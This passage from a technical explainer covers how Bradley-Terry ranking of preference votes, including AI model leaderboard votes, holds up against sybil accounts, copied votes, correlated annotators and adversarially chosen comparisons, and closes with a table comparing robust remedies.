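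A trimmed mean avoids the third term, but the operator must guess the number of attackers. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) requires the share trimmed from each end to be at least the share of attackers and less than one half.

### How much copied votes are worth

Copying the nine honest annotators once lowers the standard error from 0.224 to 0.158 and narrows the 95% interval to 0.38–1.00. But the estimate still varies as much as one from ninety votes, so such intervals would contain the true gap only 83% of the time. With ten copies of every vote, coverage would drop to 46%.

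The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted, independent votes that would give the same precision. For independent votes of equal variance with weights w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw².

If every vote appears twice, the data contain ninety distinct votes of weight 2, and the effective sample size is 180²/360 = 90. Uneven copying does more harm because it lowers the effective sample size. If one annotator's ten votes each appear five times and the other eight annotators' eighty votes each appear once, it falls to 130²/330 ≈ 51. The forty extra records therefore make the estimate less precise than it was with the original ninety votes, even though the usual standard error shrinks. Merging the copies restores the effective sample size to 90.

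Votes can also be partly redundant without being copies, because one person's votes reflect the same taste. If any two votes by the same person have correlation ρ and each person casts m votes, then n votes are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For exact duplicates, m = 2 and ρ = 1, so the formula halves the count, as before. With ten votes per person and ρ = 0.1, ninety votes are worth 47 independent ones. For Kohli's nine AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.4, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4) = 2.1, close to his estimate of two. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.5 independent ones.

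Ignoring this correlation can make a ranking look much more certain than it is. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI video generators, ranks six models using 2,696 votes from seven annotators. It computes confidence intervals by resampling individual votes, which treats the votes as independent. Each annotator cast about 385 votes, so even a within-person correlation of 0.01 would reduce the effective number of votes to about 560, and the correct intervals would be 2.2 times as wide as those reported. Resampling whole annotators would account for the correlation, but seven annotators are too few for this method to work well.

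One can also correct the standard error without estimating ρ. The method sums the residuals within each account, squares these totals and adds the squares. The corrected standard error is the square root of the result divided by the information. For the thirteen accounts, this is √131/32.3 = 0.35, twice the usual value of 0.176, and the 95% interval becomes −0.85 to 0.54. If the operator knew that one person controlled the four unanimous accounts and combined their residuals into one total, the standard error would be 0.61. The interval would then run from −1.35 to 1.04, which includes the honest gap of 0.693. The estimate would still be −0.154, with B ahead, but the interval would make clear that this is not strong evidence.

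### Counting people equally

Giving every person the same total weight reduces precision most when a few people vote far more than the rest. Suppose 1,000 people cast one vote each on a pair of items and another ten cast 100 each. The table compares three ways of weighting these 2,000 votes.

| Weighting | Share of weight held by the ten | Effective votes, ρ = 0 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
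| Every vote counts equally | 50% | 2,000 | 336 |
| At most ten votes' weight per person | 9% | 1,198 | 1,091 |
| Every person counts equally | 1% | 1,020 | 1,019 |

If all votes are independent, giving each person equal total weight loses nearly half the information. But if votes from the same person have a correlation of only 0.1, it makes the result about three times as informative as counting every vote equally. At that correlation, a hundred votes from one person carry about as much information as nine votes from different people, so a cap of ten votes per person is close to the most precise weighting possible.

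The correlation is therefore worth measuring before anyone rejects a cap as wasteful. But estimating it requires account labels, and a person who votes through several sybil accounts can hide part of it.

### Adding honest comparisons

An adversary might also interfere by choosing which pairs people compare, without casting any false votes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*. In their model, each pair of n items first enters the comparison graph independently with probability p. The adversary then sees the graph and can add any other pairs. People compare every pair in the final graph L times, and all their answers follow the true Bradley-Terry scores.

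Extra honest votes ought to help, but they can make the graph very uneven, and many of the proofs that a method works rely on an even graph. In some related problems, such as filling in missing entries of a table, extra correct data can make standard methods fail. Yang and colleagues therefore weighted the pairs to undo the unevenness:

1. Look at which pairs were compared, but not at the results.
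2. Give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 2np for any item.
3. Within these limits, choose the weights that make the graph as well connected as possible. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve approximately in time nearly proportional to the size of the graph.
4. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores by maximum likelihood with these weights.

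To identify the best K items, this method needs at most a constant factor more votes than the optimum if item K leads the next one by a small margin. For larger margins, it needs at most log² n times the optimum. Yang and colleagues left open whether the weights were necessary and gave one very uneven graph on which the ordinary fit still succeeded.

Early evidence favoured weighting for the spectral estimator. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, note that adding an edge can reduce the graph's spectral gap, which measures how quickly a random walk's position stops depending on its starting point. Their guarantee for the unweighted method requires this gap to stay above a fixed level. In a simulation with three blocks of items, one heavily compared and one sparsely, weighting reduced the error. It made little difference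 on an evenly sampled graph. But the simulation compared the two methods on the same graph, so it doesn't show that the extra comparisons increased the error.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, have since proved that weighting is unnecessary. Their adversary is stronger and may see the first results, and even the true scores, before choosing more comparisons. With high probability, the error in every item's score is still at most a constant times

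κ (ln n)^(3/2) / √λ,

for both ordinary maximum likelihood and the unweighted spectral estimator. Here κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, and λ is the algebraic connectivity of the final graph, with each pair counted as often as people compared it. This number is small when some group of items has few comparisons with the rest. Adding comparisons can never reduce it, so the bound can only improve.

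The bound is about ln n times the one for the weighted fit, so weighting could have a small advantage, but none appeared in Yang and Ma's simulations. Adding every missing comparison among the bottom third of the items reduced the errors of both unweighted methods, which then did about as well as the weighted fit.

The theorem covers only votes that follow one shared set of scores. If the adversary also chooses the voters, for example by recruiting people from a group with unusual tastes, the pooled scores will move even if every vote is sincere.

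### Where the votes go

Even without an adversary, the choice of pairs can matter as much as the number of votes. Yang and Ma resampled real Arena votes on thirty models to build two data sets of 1,650 comparisons each, with every model appearing 110 times. Both started from the same kind of random graph, but the additional comparisons stayed within groups of three models in the first and linked models at random across the whole set in the second. The median connectivity was 8 in the first and 95 in the second, and the second produced scores closer to those from held-out votes.

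Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair separately. One part of their bound depends on the whole graph and the other on the pair's effective resistance, which is calculated by treating each comparison as an electrical resistor. Two items with many short paths between them have a low resistance. In the tournament of F, G and H, removing the matches between F and H triples the resistance between them, from two-thirds to twice that of a single pair's matches.

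Detecting corrupted pairs requires many votes on the same pair, and detecting copied accounts requires annotators to judge the same pairs. Spreading votes across many pairs gives more precise scores but leaves less overlap for both checks.

Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a looser assumption also makes it more important which pairs are compared. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) assumes only that the items have an order and that an item's chance of winning never falls as its opponent gets weaker. If F beats G two times out of three and G beats H two times out of three, the Bradley-Terry model gives F an 80% chance against H. The looser model allows anything from 67% to 100%, and more votes on the two observed pairs cannot narrow that range.

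Pananjady and colleagues show that the precision lost by dropping the Bradley-Terry formula depends on which pairs are compared. If every item is compared only with one common reference item, the votes may give no information about how the other items compare, and the worst-case error is no better than that of assigning every pair a 50% chance. When votes cover all pairs, or pairs chosen at random, the looser model increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. Simple win counts also avoid the formula, but as Fang and colleagues note, they ignore indirect comparisons.

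### Labels, repeated votes and trusted answers

Most remedies that work against sybils need data that many collections lack. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the judgements of different groups of annotators, reports that few preference data sets have several annotators per item and keep each annotator's labels. HelpSteer2, for example, contains only combined ratings. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two annotators judge the same item.

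In MultiPref, one of the exceptions, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons, but four judgments are still too few for a robust vote on a single comparison. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a majority vote among them would need a tie-breaking rule for about half the comparisons.

Collecting repeated votes from the same people also reduces precision if their tastes differ. With 900 votes and a within-person correlation of 0.1, asking 900 people once each gives 900 effective votes. Asking 90 people ten times each gives 474, but makes it possible to fit a score to each account. The operator therefore loses nearly half the precision before applying any robust method. The real difference may be smaller because recruiting more people costs money.

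Gold questions also take up annotators' time. Adding five for each annotator who casts ten ordinary votes increases the number of questions by half. Trusted voters may take less time, because a few can be enough to choose between groups of accounts, but the operator has to find people whose honesty is beyond doubt.

### The remedies side by side

The published tests are hard to compare because they used different data and attacks. Liu and colleagues corrupted Arena annotators, Datar and colleagues added false annotators to sushi rankings, and Allouah and colleagues simulated their voters. Xie and colleagues took a step towards a common test by fitting the pooled model, Thurstone's similar model with normal errors, and Crowd-BT to the same crowdsourced judgements. But none of these studies ran the main remedies against the same attack on the same real votes.

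The small example at least treats them alike. The table below gives the gap between A and B when one attacker controls four or nine accounts that each choose B ten times. A negative gap means B is ahead. With the honest votes alone, the gap in the pooled fit is 0.693.

The Huber-LASSO entries use their own scale, on which least squares gives the honest votes a gap of 0.33. Trimming removes as many votes as the attacker cast. The loop filter's entries come from the four-item version of the example, with all false votes on one pair. The Byzantine Spectral Ranking entries assume ten opponents as good as B, the cutoff from its experiments, plus signs only and a median halfway between the two middle sums. The test of voting records uses clean past votes. Luo and colleagues emphasise that, with weights on single votes, the data determine the scores only because most comparisons are reliable.

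The example also favours merging and the test of voting records, which attackers can evade by voting less uniformly.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Data needed | False share tolerated | Cost on honest votes | Four attackers | Nine attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | Votes are honest and independent | Votes | Under a quarter of votes here | None | −0.154 | −0.693 |
| Crowd-BT, starting from the pooled fit | Pooled order is right | Account labels | Under a quarter here | Unknown; a gain if skills differ | −1.34 or lower | B ahead |
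| Trimmed likelihood | First fit is right | Votes, number of false votes | Under a quarter here | Gap of 1.050 if a tenth is trimmed | −1.253 | B ahead, no finite gap |
| Huber-LASSO | False votes stand out | Votes | Under a quarter here | Gap of 0.50 instead of 0.33 | −0.143 | −0.500 |
| Flip-rate correction, 10% | Votes flip at random | Votes, flip rate | Under a quarter here | Gap of 0.887 if no votes flipped | −0.193 | −0.887 |
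| Weights on single votes | Most votes are reliable and first fit is right | Votes, item features | Unknown for targeted attacks | Unknown | B ahead | B ahead |
| Loop filter | Honest pairs are a majority across every cut | Many votes on many pairs | At most 0.8% of an item's pairs, by proof | Unknown | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Byzantine Spectral Ranking | Honest annotators share one set of scores | Labels, many annotators on the same pairs | Under half, though the bound is empty at real sizes | None here | 0.693 | −1.54 |
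| Test of voting records | Past votes are clean | Labels, past votes | Any | Flags up to 1% of honest accounts | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Merging copies | Only copies agree so often | Labels, shared comparisons | Any, if false accounts vote alike | Some mistaken merges | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Median | Most accounts judging an item are honest | Labels, several votes per account | Under half | Efficiency of 0.65 | 0.368 | −1.522 |
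| Trimmed mean, four from each end | At most four attackers | Labels, several votes per account | Four accounts | Same as the median with nine accounts | 0.373 | −1.336 |
| Regularised median, L = 0.1 | Accounts are hard to open | Labels, several votes per account | Any, at up to 0.1 per account | Average gap of 0.35 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Regularised median with vouching | Trusted users are honest | Vouches, pretrusted users | Any number of untrusted accounts | Average gap of 0.35 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
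| Cap of ten votes per account | Accounts are hard to open | Labels | Same as the pooled fit | None here | −0.154 | −0.693 |
| Identity check | An authority can tell people apart | Proof of identity | Any number of accounts per person | Loses people who refuse | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| List of answers and trusted votes | Trusted voters have the right tastes | Labels, about 21 trusted votes | More than half | Cost of trusted votes | 0.693 | 0.693 |
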